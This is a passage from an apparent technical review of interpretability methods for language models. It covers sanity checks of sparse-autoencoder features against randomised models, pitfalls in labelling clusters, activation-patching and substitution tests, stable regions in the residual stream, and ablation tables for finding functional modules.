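In the re-randomised versions, the random numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replaced. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 features per SAE. In a test called fuzzing, it was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fit the label.

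In Pythia-6.9B, the accuracy curves for this test overlapped for the trained model and all three random versions, while the control scored close to chance. The control used the trained weights but gave a token a different starting vector each time it occurred, whereas the random versions had untrained layers but kept each token's starting vector the same. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough for high scores, even if the layers have learned nothing. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that also found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

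The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise, so most of their features were still active on only one or a few tokens in late layers. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and had accurate labels.

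A label can score well even when the feature it describes does not distinguish between a word's meanings. In layer 12 of the Step 0 version, for example, one feature was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A label that mentions the word "trainers" would predict this feature well.

Random weights can also preserve information about a text's subject or tone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used a BERT model with random weights and averaged the token vectors in each of 300 film-review sentences. A simple classifier could use these averages to predict better than chance whether a review was positive. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

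### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The team tested three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
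- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

These results are for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active at a time. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

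| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then used each label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature, as half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder.

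Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, in 30 comparisons across two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

The comparison of labels, 0.88 against 0.90, is also less damaging than it looks. A label describes when a feature is active, and the soft-frozen version still learns this because its encoder trains freely. Its directions can also change a fair amount, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free. The frozen encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. Still, a striking number of nearly random activation patterns in a trained model can receive a fairly predictive label.

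The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features, which k-means also tends to find.

### From SAE features to clusters

Both experiments test SAEs, but the concern about labels also applies to clusters. Researchers name clusters from the same kind of examples, and even an untrained model gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector. If its layers do not spread these vectors too far apart, k-means with enough clusters will return groups that each contain a single word, and these groups are easy to label.

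The concern is probably weaker when there are few clusters. If the starting vectors are random, "nurse" is no closer to "doctor" than to "bridge". With 64 clusters for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most clusters would mix unrelated words. Random weights alone are therefore unlikely to explain broad clusters such as the verbs and place names in Qwen2.5. Learned starting vectors might explain them, because they already place related words near each other. Comparing the two re-randomised versions would distinguish between these explanations.

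No published experiment seems to have run a labelling test on clusters from an untrained language model. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) comes closest. It ran k-means on a transformer's last-token vectors at different points in training. Late in training, the clusters matched the task the model was performing, especially in the higher layers, while clusters of the starting vectors changed little. This is good evidence that training can create groups, but the experiment measured agreement with known tasks, not whether a reader could tell learned clusters from unlearned ones. The Qwen2.5 decoy test still lacks that comparison.

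### An illusion in BERT

A label can also be accurate in one corpus and wrong in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that a single neuron in BERT, or a direction that combines several neurons, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

The paper traces the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to common text collections covering only a small part of the possible English sentences. These two causes can work together. If sentences with similar meanings lie close together, the ones furthest along a direction will often come from the same neighbourhood and share a theme. In another corpus, the sentences furthest along the same direction may come from a different neighbourhood and share a different theme.

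For example, suppose each sentence is a point in two dimensions, and a direction scores it by adding its two coordinates. In a corpus of questions, sentences about songs lie near (5, 0) and sentences about cooking near (1, 1), so the highest-scoring sentences are all about songs. In an encyclopedia, sentences about battles lie near (0, 6) and sentences about rivers near (2, 1), so the highest-scoring sentences are all about battles. The top sentences in each corpus share a topic even though the direction represents neither songs nor battles.

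Clusters are less prone to this illusion, because their members must be close in every dimension. Songs and battles are far apart here and would be unlikely to share a cluster if k-means were fitted to both. But k-means fitted only to the questions, with k = 2, puts its centroids at songs and cooking. If we then assign each sentence in the encyclopedia to the nearest centroid, the sentences about battles join the cooking cluster, because their squared distance is 26 to the cooking centroid and 61 to the songs centroid. The sentences about rivers join it too, so the label "cooking", which was accurate for the questions, is wrong for the whole encyclopedia.

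Checking distances can reveal part of the problem. The battles are about 5 units from the cooking centroid, much further than the cooking sentences, so a researcher could leave them unassigned. The rivers are only 1 unit away, so a researcher would have to read the new examples to see that the label does not fit them.

### A sound labelling test

A good test treats the label as a prediction about tokens that the labeller has not seen:

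1. Fit the clusters and write the labels on one set of documents. Let the labeller answer that there is no pattern, and include some random sets of tokens to see how often it names them anyway.
2. Assign tokens from other documents to the fixed clusters. Give a separate judge the label and ask which tokens belong.
3. Sample members at every distance from the centroid, for example ten from each tenth of the cluster, and report accuracy at each distance.
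4. For every member, include a decoy from another cluster with the same current token. If some tokens have no such decoys, use tokens of similar frequency and report those results separately.
5. Repeat the test with labels swapped between clusters. Paulo and colleagues' random labels scored 0.51 on average, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.
6. Run the whole procedure on untrained copies of the model and on a second corpus, keeping the original centroids and labels for the latter.

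Matched decoys matter because random ones rarely contain the word that the cluster's members share. For a cluster of medical uses of "in", the label "the word 'in'" would separate its members from random tokens almost perfectly, but would do no better than chance against other uses of "in". Paulo and colleagues point out this weakness in their own tests. One of their labels, for verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 when the judge saw the marked tokens but 0.43 when it had to recognise the passages.

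A test with equal numbers of members and decoys also hides labels that are too broad. Suppose a cluster contains one token in 1,000, and the judge accepts 90% of its members and 5% of all other tokens. Accuracy on the balanced test is 92.5%, but in ordinary text fewer than 2% of the tokens the judge accepts belong to the cluster. Researchers should also report how often the label fits a random token.

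*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a result with those from several randomised versions of the model. If the trained model beats all B random copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Partly trained copies can show when a grouping appears during training. The paper also suggests rotating the vectors at random, but this does not help with k-means, because rotation leaves all distances, and therefore the clusters, unchanged.

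### Coherence without use

A cluster that passes this test is coherent in the sense that its members share a property that a reader can name and recognise in new text, and that random weights do not produce equally well. The model may still not use the grouping, since the test doesn't involve changing a representation or examining the output.

Paulo and colleagues found that a feature can be hard to label by the contexts that activate it but easy to label by its effect on the model's output. They strengthened SAE features in Gemma-2-9B while it generated text, and measured how well a label described the resulting change. Features whose input labels scored well on fuzzing tended to do slightly worse on this measure. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although the contexts that activated it had no simple description. It would have scored poorly on a labelling test based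 on contexts, despite its clear effect on the text.

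## Does the model treat the members of a cluster alike?

If the model treats the members of a cluster alike, the differences between them should have little effect on the later layers. A researcher can check this with a substitution test, which uses activation patching to replace the vector at one position and layer. Replacing it with another member of the same cluster, or with the cluster's centroid, should change the predictions very little, while replacing it with a member of a different cluster should change them a lot.

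### Measuring a substitution

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and q its probabilities after the substitution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens y of p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Suppose p gives "to" a probability of 0.9 and "for" a probability of 0.1. If a substitution changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.037 nats. If it reverses them, the divergence is 1.76 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version, averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

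The change in loss is simpler to compute but depends on which token came next. If the probabilities of "to" and "for" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss rises by 0.12 when the next token is "to" and falls by 0.69 when it is "for". Weighted by the original probabilities p, these changes average 0.037, which equals the KL divergence. In a small sample, the rises and falls can cancel out and hide a real effect.

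Within-cluster substitutions tend to look harmless whatever the model does, because they move vectors only a short distance. Replacing vectors with their centroids moves them less as the number of clusters, k, grows, and not at all once every vector has its own cluster. Members of one cluster are also closer together, on average, than members of different clusters. Suppose the vectors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means splits them at 0.5, and the model's output equals its input. Swapping two random vectors from the same half changes the output by 1/6 on average, compared with 1/2 for two from different halves. Crossing 0.5 therefore seems to matter three times as much, even though the model has no boundary there. The difference disappears at equal distances, since moving from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the output as much as moving from 0.3 to 0.4.

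### Stable regions

A model with a real boundary would respond more to a step across it than to an equally long step elsewhere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such boundaries. They recorded the vectors A and B at the last token of two prompts, just after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in small steps:

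X(α) = A + α(B − A)

For 50 values of α between 0 and 1, they put X(α) into the run on the first prompt and measured how far the last layer's vector moved from its original value.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". As α increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed, then changed suddenly, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output hardly changes stable regions. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to α, which they interpret as movement within one region. That interpretation is less certain because they divided each change in output by its final value, so the result shows that the change was gradual, but not that it was small.

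The regions may reflect the predicted continuation more than the meaning of the last word. In one of the three pairs that the team classed as dissimilar, the texts differed only in whether "her" or "him" came after "picked up the phone to call". The model's top prediction was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

The team then tested Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models. In OLMo models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly along the path. The jump became steeper as training progressed, but this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Unlike many readable labels, stable regions distinguish trained models from random ones. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not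 in Gemma.

K-means places each boundary halfway between two centroids, whatever the later layers compute, so its cells need not match the stable regions. If the centroids lie at 0 and 1 and the output jumps at 0.3, vectors between 0.3 and 0.5 belong to the first cluster but produce the output typical of the second. One cell can contain several stable regions, and one region can cover several cells. K-means cells are also the same in every text, while stable regions depend on the rest of the text because later attention heads combine the replaced vector with vectors from other positions.

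In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied where the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large come from. The stretches were flatter and the jump was sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Fixing the MLP outputs at their average over all the steps removed the flat stretches, while fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. Some pairs of prompts had no flat stretches. Since each further layer can absorb part of a change, substitution results from early and late layers are hard to compare.

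### Real vectors and centroids

Newer work finds a similar structure in the middle layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved vectors around circles centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant. They measured how much each small step changed the output of a few layers. Vectors from natural text lay in basins where small steps had little effect. On a circle through two such vectors, a stretch of high sensitivity separated their basins.

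The team compared the natural vectors with artificial ones that had similar statistics, such as draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Pairs of artificial vectors generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier between two vectors alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996.

The natural pairs came from random positions in a large text collection, so the basins could be much smaller than a cluster with thousands of members, and two members of the same cluster might lie in different basins. The members of a narrow cluster are usually the same token in slightly different contexts, and Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complex picture in that case.

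A centroid is an artificial vector too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built vectors from SAE features and found that they lacked the flat surroundings of real ones. If the same is true of k-means centroids, replacing a member with the centroid could change the output even when all the real members are interchangeable. Swapping one real member for another avoids this problem. Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers gradually treated artificial vectors more like natural ones, so the problem may also shrink with depth.

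### Polytopes

In some networks, two inputs can get the same processing in an exact sense. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so it is either on or off. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) groups inputs by which neurons are on. All inputs with the same on/off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and crossing a side switches a neuron on or off. Within each polytope, a network made only of ReLU layers reduces to a single formula, Wx + b.

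Inputs that share a formula can still have different outputs. In the earlier example of two neurons that compute an absolute value, 2 and 3 are in the same polytope but have different outputs. Inputs in different polytopes can have the same output, as 3 and −3 do. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues therefore suggest treating a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar formulas as one feature. They clustered GPT-2's on/off patterns with HDBSCAN and found groups with a common meaning, as they did when clustering its activations. The account is only approximate for GPT-2, because its neurons switch on gradually and its attention heads are not piecewise linear.

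Stable regions seem to be much larger than polytopes. A path between two unrelated prompts appears to cross only one edge of a stable region, although Janiak and colleagues expect many neurons to switch along it. Shinkle and Heimersheim counted these switches in GPT-2 Large and found that they were more concentrated at the edge. Many polytope boundaries may therefore lie close together there.

### Replacing keys and queries with centroids

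*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) applied a substitution test to a whole attention head. The study trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. It scored them on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second layer's single attention head then used depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

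The head's attention pattern comes from comparing queries with keys. The team collected both from 1,000 training strings and simplified the head in two ways. One version replaced each key and query with its nearest k-means centre, clustering keys and queries separately. The other kept only their first few dimensions from a singular value decomposition (SVD), a method closely related to PCA. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and simplified attention patterns, and how often the original and simplified models made the same prediction.

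With 16 clusters, k-means seemed to explain the head well. Most query clusters contained mainly one depth, and the nearest key cluster usually contained the same depth. On strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, both simplified models agreed fairly well with the original, and four SVD dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement.

The simplified model agreed with the original less often on strings with new bracket sequences, which the original still handled almost perfectly, and on strings with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. This is partly because the keys and queries strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even, and the simplified heads kept this coarse distinction but lost finer ones. When they selected the wrong bracket, it therefore tended to be an even number of positions from the correct one. The coarse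 distinction may be enough for familiar strings but not for harder ones.

K-means has a further problem with deep nesting. Its centres are averages of vectors from depths of 10 or less, so a bracket at depth 12 gets a key and query typical of shallower brackets. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the clusters on deeper strings as well might help, but a researcher cannot include every kind of input the model may receive.

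A third simplification used no data and put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket. It closely matched the original on new bracket sequences but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. A simplified model can therefore lead us to overestimate, as well as underestimate, how well the original generalises.

In a follow-up, the team trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions. This time they used only SVD, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was about as high on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of real code also indicate which bracket comes next.

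The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets than for spaces and keywords, and largest for names that had already appeared in the function. For these names, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on another language. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what followed it.

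These models are tiny, and keys and queries are not residual-stream vectors. But the results are a good reason to run any substitution test on text that differs from the text used to form the clusters.

### Position within a cluster

When members are not interchangeable, a description has to record where each vector lies within its cluster. The method that Shafran and colleagues use, a mixture of factor analyzers, does this by writing each vector as

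x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are its ten local directions, and z is the position along them. Starting from k-means centres fitted to 4 million vectors, Shafran and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions and noise together, so as to make the training vectors as probable as possible.

One broad region in Llama-3.1-8B covers films, and its local directions separate genres. A narrow region holds the token "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers.

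The team fitted new mixtures to benchmark data to find out which parts of the description the models use. They used labelled examples to select the relevant centres and directions, then swapped these between prompts and checked whether the answers changed as expected. The table shows accuracy in Gemma-2-2B for this method and two others. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to learn which directions to swap.

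| Variable | SAE | Centres and local directions | Centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Position of the right answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The local directions add nothing for the three geographical variables but are essential for the answer's position. Vectors in the same region must therefore indicate different answers, and the model uses that difference. Replacing each vector with the centre of its region would remove a variable that determines the model's output.

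More clusters could recover the answer's position. But separating the four possible positions in each of 1,000 regions would take 4,000 clusters, and k-means would use extra clusters for larger differences first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full method beat SAEs on all four variables, but PCA beat the full method on the answer's position (74.3% against 70.5%). The team tested the centres on their own only in Gemma.

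### Training a model to use only codes

The codebook models of Tamkin and colleagues are the extreme case. When such a model uses one code at each point, it replaces every vector with the nearest code, so the later layers cannot distinguish the members of a cluster. The model passes the substitution test by construction, and the drop in its performance indicates how useful the differences between members were.

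On ordinary text, predictions got considerably worse even with several codes. Tamkin and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and replaced each attention head's output with a sum of 8 codes, leaving the MLPs unrestricted. This raised the prediction loss from 2.41 to 2.74, slightly worse than an unrestricted model with 160 million parameters (2.72). With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55. The restricted model could also adapt to the codes during training, which a model under study normally cannot do.

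In the experiment with the 100-state machine, swapping the codes in a single MLP layer changed the predictions much less than swapping them in several, because the other layers still encoded the original state. A small change after a substitution in one component is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the difference between the original and its substitute.

### Why successful steering is weak evidence

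As evidence for a cluster, researchers often move a vector towards its centroid and show that the text changes as expected. Shafran and colleagues did this on a large scale by replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ, where μ is a region's centre. They used the prompt "I think that" with 15 values of α, and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. The median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher in Llama-3.1-8B, where one of the two layers did worse. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than moving the vector.

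These scores show that the centroids are useful for control, but not that the members around them are interchangeable. A centroid also carries the identity of its cluster's most common token, as the "org" centroid did in Qwen2.5. If steering towards a medical cluster for "patient" produces medical text, the effect may come from the word "patient" alone.

Finlayson and colleagues provide better evidence that boundaries matter. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between the two languages' centroids. On web text from outside Wikipedia, the best fixed strength left 8.2% of next tokens in a script other than Chinese. Adjusting the strength for each vector so that the vector landed in a basin reduced this to 6.6%. The improvement is modest, and the groups came from language labels rather than clustering, but the experiment tests where a vector lands as well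 as its direction.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Patching can also succeed through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a small network that copies its input x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the hidden state for the input 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for the input 5. The patch works because it uses a difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to change the second, which is always zero in normal use. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network stores its input along this direction.

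Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model relies partly on which name came first to predict it. They used DAS to learn a direction for this information at two places in the model, then patched in values from sentences with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong name in the model's output. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the advantage on average.

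| Patch | In an MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the ignored part, and patching the whole vector did not reproduce the effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The team recommends patching the residual stream because no earlier component's output can bypass the patch at that position.

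In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions and instead see them as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They regard the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, since it reversed only 4.2% of predictions. In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that training such a direction can simply make it produce the other fact's answer.

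Their main technical argument uses the same small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is a correct one, because the third value carries the input. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so a correct direction would fail the check. This result depends on the vector's length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as in the usual patching formula, patching moves the output from 1 to 5. But the misleading direction then passes too, so the check cannot separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

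Both teams found that the name information was much easier to patch in the residual stream than in the MLP. Replacing a whole residual-stream vector with a centroid is therefore fairly unlikely to activate a dormant pathway. The risk is greater when the centroid replaces an MLP activation, or when the patch changes only a few principal components.

### Controls for a substitution test

A researcher can separate these explanations by comparing several replacements for the same vector.

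| Replacement | What it tests | Expected effect if the cluster is a unit |
|---|---|---|
| A real member of the same cluster, from another document | Whether members are interchangeable | Small |
| The cluster's centroid | Whether the average can stand in for them | Small |
| The centroid of a randomly chosen cluster | Whether any centroid would do | Large |
| The average of the same token's vectors in other clusters | Whether the cluster adds anything to token identity | Larger than for the cluster's own centroid |
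| A real vector from a neighbouring cluster, at the same distance as the member | Whether the boundary matters | Larger than for the member |

For a cluster of medical uses of "in", the same-token control is the average of all other uses of "in". If this control changes the predictions no more than the medical centroid does, the model is responding to the word rather than its medical use. If the matched neighbour changes the predictions no more than the member does, k-means has probably separated uses that the model treats alike. If real members preserve the predictions but the centroid does not, the problem may be that the centroid is an artificial vector.

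The effect on the next several tokens also matters, because later positions use the replacement vector too. A cluster member from another document may carry information about that document's subject, which could leave the next word unchanged but alter the rest of the sentence.

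## Do different clusters use different parts of the model?

K-means groups tokens, so the distance between their vectors is only indirect evidence about functional modules, which are groups of model parts. The same heads and MLPs can process two clusters that are far apart, easy to label and useful for steering. Clusters that are close together can also be processed by different parts.

The same part of a model can produce outputs that fall in different clusters. If a layer multiplies every input by 10, it turns 1 and −1 into 10 and −10, which k-means with k = 2 puts in separate clusters. Both values depend on the same weight, so removing it eliminates both.

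Different parts of the model can also produce vectors in the same cluster. For example, a text might say that Anna lives in Paris and later start to repeat the sentence with "Anna lives in". An induction head can copy "Paris" from the first occurrence. After "The capital of France is", there may be nothing to copy, so the model has to recall the name, probably with its MLPs. Just before the prediction, the vectors for the two texts may both fall in a cluster of contexts where "Paris" comes next, but removing the induction head would mainly harm the prediction about Anna.

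### A table of parts and clusters

The direct test is to remove the parts one at a time and see which clusters suffer:

1. Fit the clusters on one set of documents, and assign the tokens of a second set to them.
2. Run the intact model on the second set and record its loss for each token.
3. Replace the output of one head or MLP with its average, run the model again, and average the rise in loss over each cluster. Keep the original cluster labels, because removing an early part can change the vectors.
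4. Repeat this for every part. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,056 runs, one for each head and each MLP.

The result is a table with a row for each part and a column for each cluster. Here is one possible result for two parts and two clusters, in nats:

| Part removed | Rise in loss, cluster 1 | Rise in loss, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A researcher who tested only A might conclude that it belongs to cluster 1. But B also harms cluster 1 four times as much as cluster 2. Cluster 1 is simply more fragile, and A matters twice as much as B to both clusters. The next table is different:

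| Part removed | Rise in loss, cluster 1 | Rise in loss, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 |

These parts of the model are specialised. A difference in overall fragility between the clusters can't explain the pattern, because each cluster is the more fragile one in one of the two rows.

One way to summarise such a table is to multiply the two numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and divide by the product of the other two. The first table gives 1, which means no specialisation, and the second gives 64. Values in between are harder to interpret. If removing A raises the loss by 0.40 on cluster 1 and 0.10 on cluster 2, and removing B raises it by 0.20 and 0.15, the ratio is 3. The parts differ in degree, but both still matter more to cluster 1. The ratio also becomes unstable when an effect is close to zero, and it has no clear meaning when removing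 a part lowers the loss.

### Explanations to rule out

Differences in baseline loss alone can make one cluster seem to depend more than another on the same part of the model. Suppose removing a part lowers the correct token's score by 1 everywhere. Where the model gave that token a probability of 0.99, the loss rises by 0.017. Where it gave 0.5, the loss rises by 0.62, 36 times as much. This effect can't produce a crossed pattern by itself, because the confident cluster's loss rises less whichever part is removed. But it can make one cluster look much more sensitive than the other, so it is best to compare clusters with similar baseline losses or to report changes in score as well.

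A table with 1,056 parts and 64 clusters has 67,584 entries, so some will also be large by chance. If the change in loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1 and each cluster has 400 tokens, the largest entry will be about 0.2 even if no part has any real effect. Repeating the analysis on random partitions with the same cluster sizes shows how much apparent specialisation noise produces. Using some documents to choose the parts and clusters with the largest effects, and others to measure those effects again, avoids the circularity of selecting and testing on the same data, which also affects tests of whether clusters are separate.

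Partitions by the current token and by the next token are stronger baselines than random partitions, which almost any grouping related to the text will beat. For example, if one head helps to close brackets, removing it will harm predictions in a cluster of contexts that precede closing brackets, but grouping contexts by their next token would show the same effect without any clustering. The clusters add information only if occurrences of the same token in different clusters depend on different parts of the model.

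An experiment that removes parts of a model also needs a comparison group of other parts. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies attention heads that help the small model Pythia-14M use context to work out which sense of a word applies. It compares removing these heads with removing others from the same layer whose attention to the relevant context words had not grown as the model improved at the task. Removing the target heads made the model worse at distinguishing senses.

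The hardest problem is that some parts can act as backups for others. If A and A′ can both do a job, removing either one may reduce performance by 0.02 while removing both reduces it by 0.40, and a table of single removals won't show this. Backup can also create a false crossed pattern. For example, A and B may each work on both clusters, but other heads can stand in for A only in cluster 2 and for B only in cluster 1. Removing A then harms cluster 1, and removing B harms cluster 2. Researchers can check for backup by removing several parts together, or by holding the outputs of later parts at their original values so that they cannot compensate.

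### Crossed patterns between tasks

No one appears to have published this whole test on clusters of token representations. The closest large experiment, by Han and colleagues, used labelled tasks instead of clusters. They gave each model pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's importance to a task by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores. They then took the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task and, during a different task, replaced those neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in the pair.

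| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy, other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy, tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the neurons for one kind of task also hurt that kind far more than disrupting the neurons for the others did, so differences in how fragile the tasks are can't explain the result. Shared vocabulary isn't enough to explain it either. GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, represents the meanings of social and physical words but had only the broad division between language and everything else.

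These modules are loose, since two tasks of the same kind shared only 12.9% of the neurons important to either, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. When the team clustered the 46 tasks by how many neurons they shared, the groups largely matched the four kinds, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.78. This clustering could find modules because its input already measured which parts of the model each task uses, which token vectors don't measure.

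Models differ in how they divide tasks among their parts. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) examines attention heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy a word's meaning, which helps with tasks such as translation. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads did not reduce accuracy on synonyms. In Pythia-6.9B, removing them damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the meaning-copying heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens. So even if removing each set of heads damages only its own task in one model, that is weak evidence that another model has the same modules.

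### Task clusters in a small transformer

Wu and Varshney explicitly link clusters to modules in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*. They start from the hypothesis that vectors for the same task lie close together, and compare this arrangement to the brain's functional modules and topographic maps.

They trained a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 50 artificial tasks. Each task maps single input tokens to output tokens and has an average of 152 different instructions. Many tasks share inputs, so the model has to use the instruction to find the right output. Some instructions for different tasks differ by only one word. K-means on the vectors at the input token mostly separated even these, so the clusters reflected the task and not just the wording.

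Wu and Varshney could also accurately predict the output for a new instruction from the nearest training vectors. In LLaMA-7B, the vectors for 16 natural-language tasks grouped by whether the task involved knowledge, linguistics or translation, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.87 at the best layer.

Wu and Varshney changed the training by first teaching a model to predict the task's identity from the instruction. The model then learned the tasks faster and reached higher accuracy, which suggests that identifying the task helps the model perform it. But none of these checks removes a head or a neuron from a trained model, so they can't show whether the model uses 50 modules or a single mechanism that reads both the task and the input from the vector.

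In a mechanism of the second kind, the early layers could write a code for the task into the vector, and one later MLP could use this code and the input to look up the answer. The codes would form 50 clusters, but every task would use the same attention heads and the same MLP. Different tasks might still use different neurons in that MLP, which only a finer test could show.

### Starting from the heads

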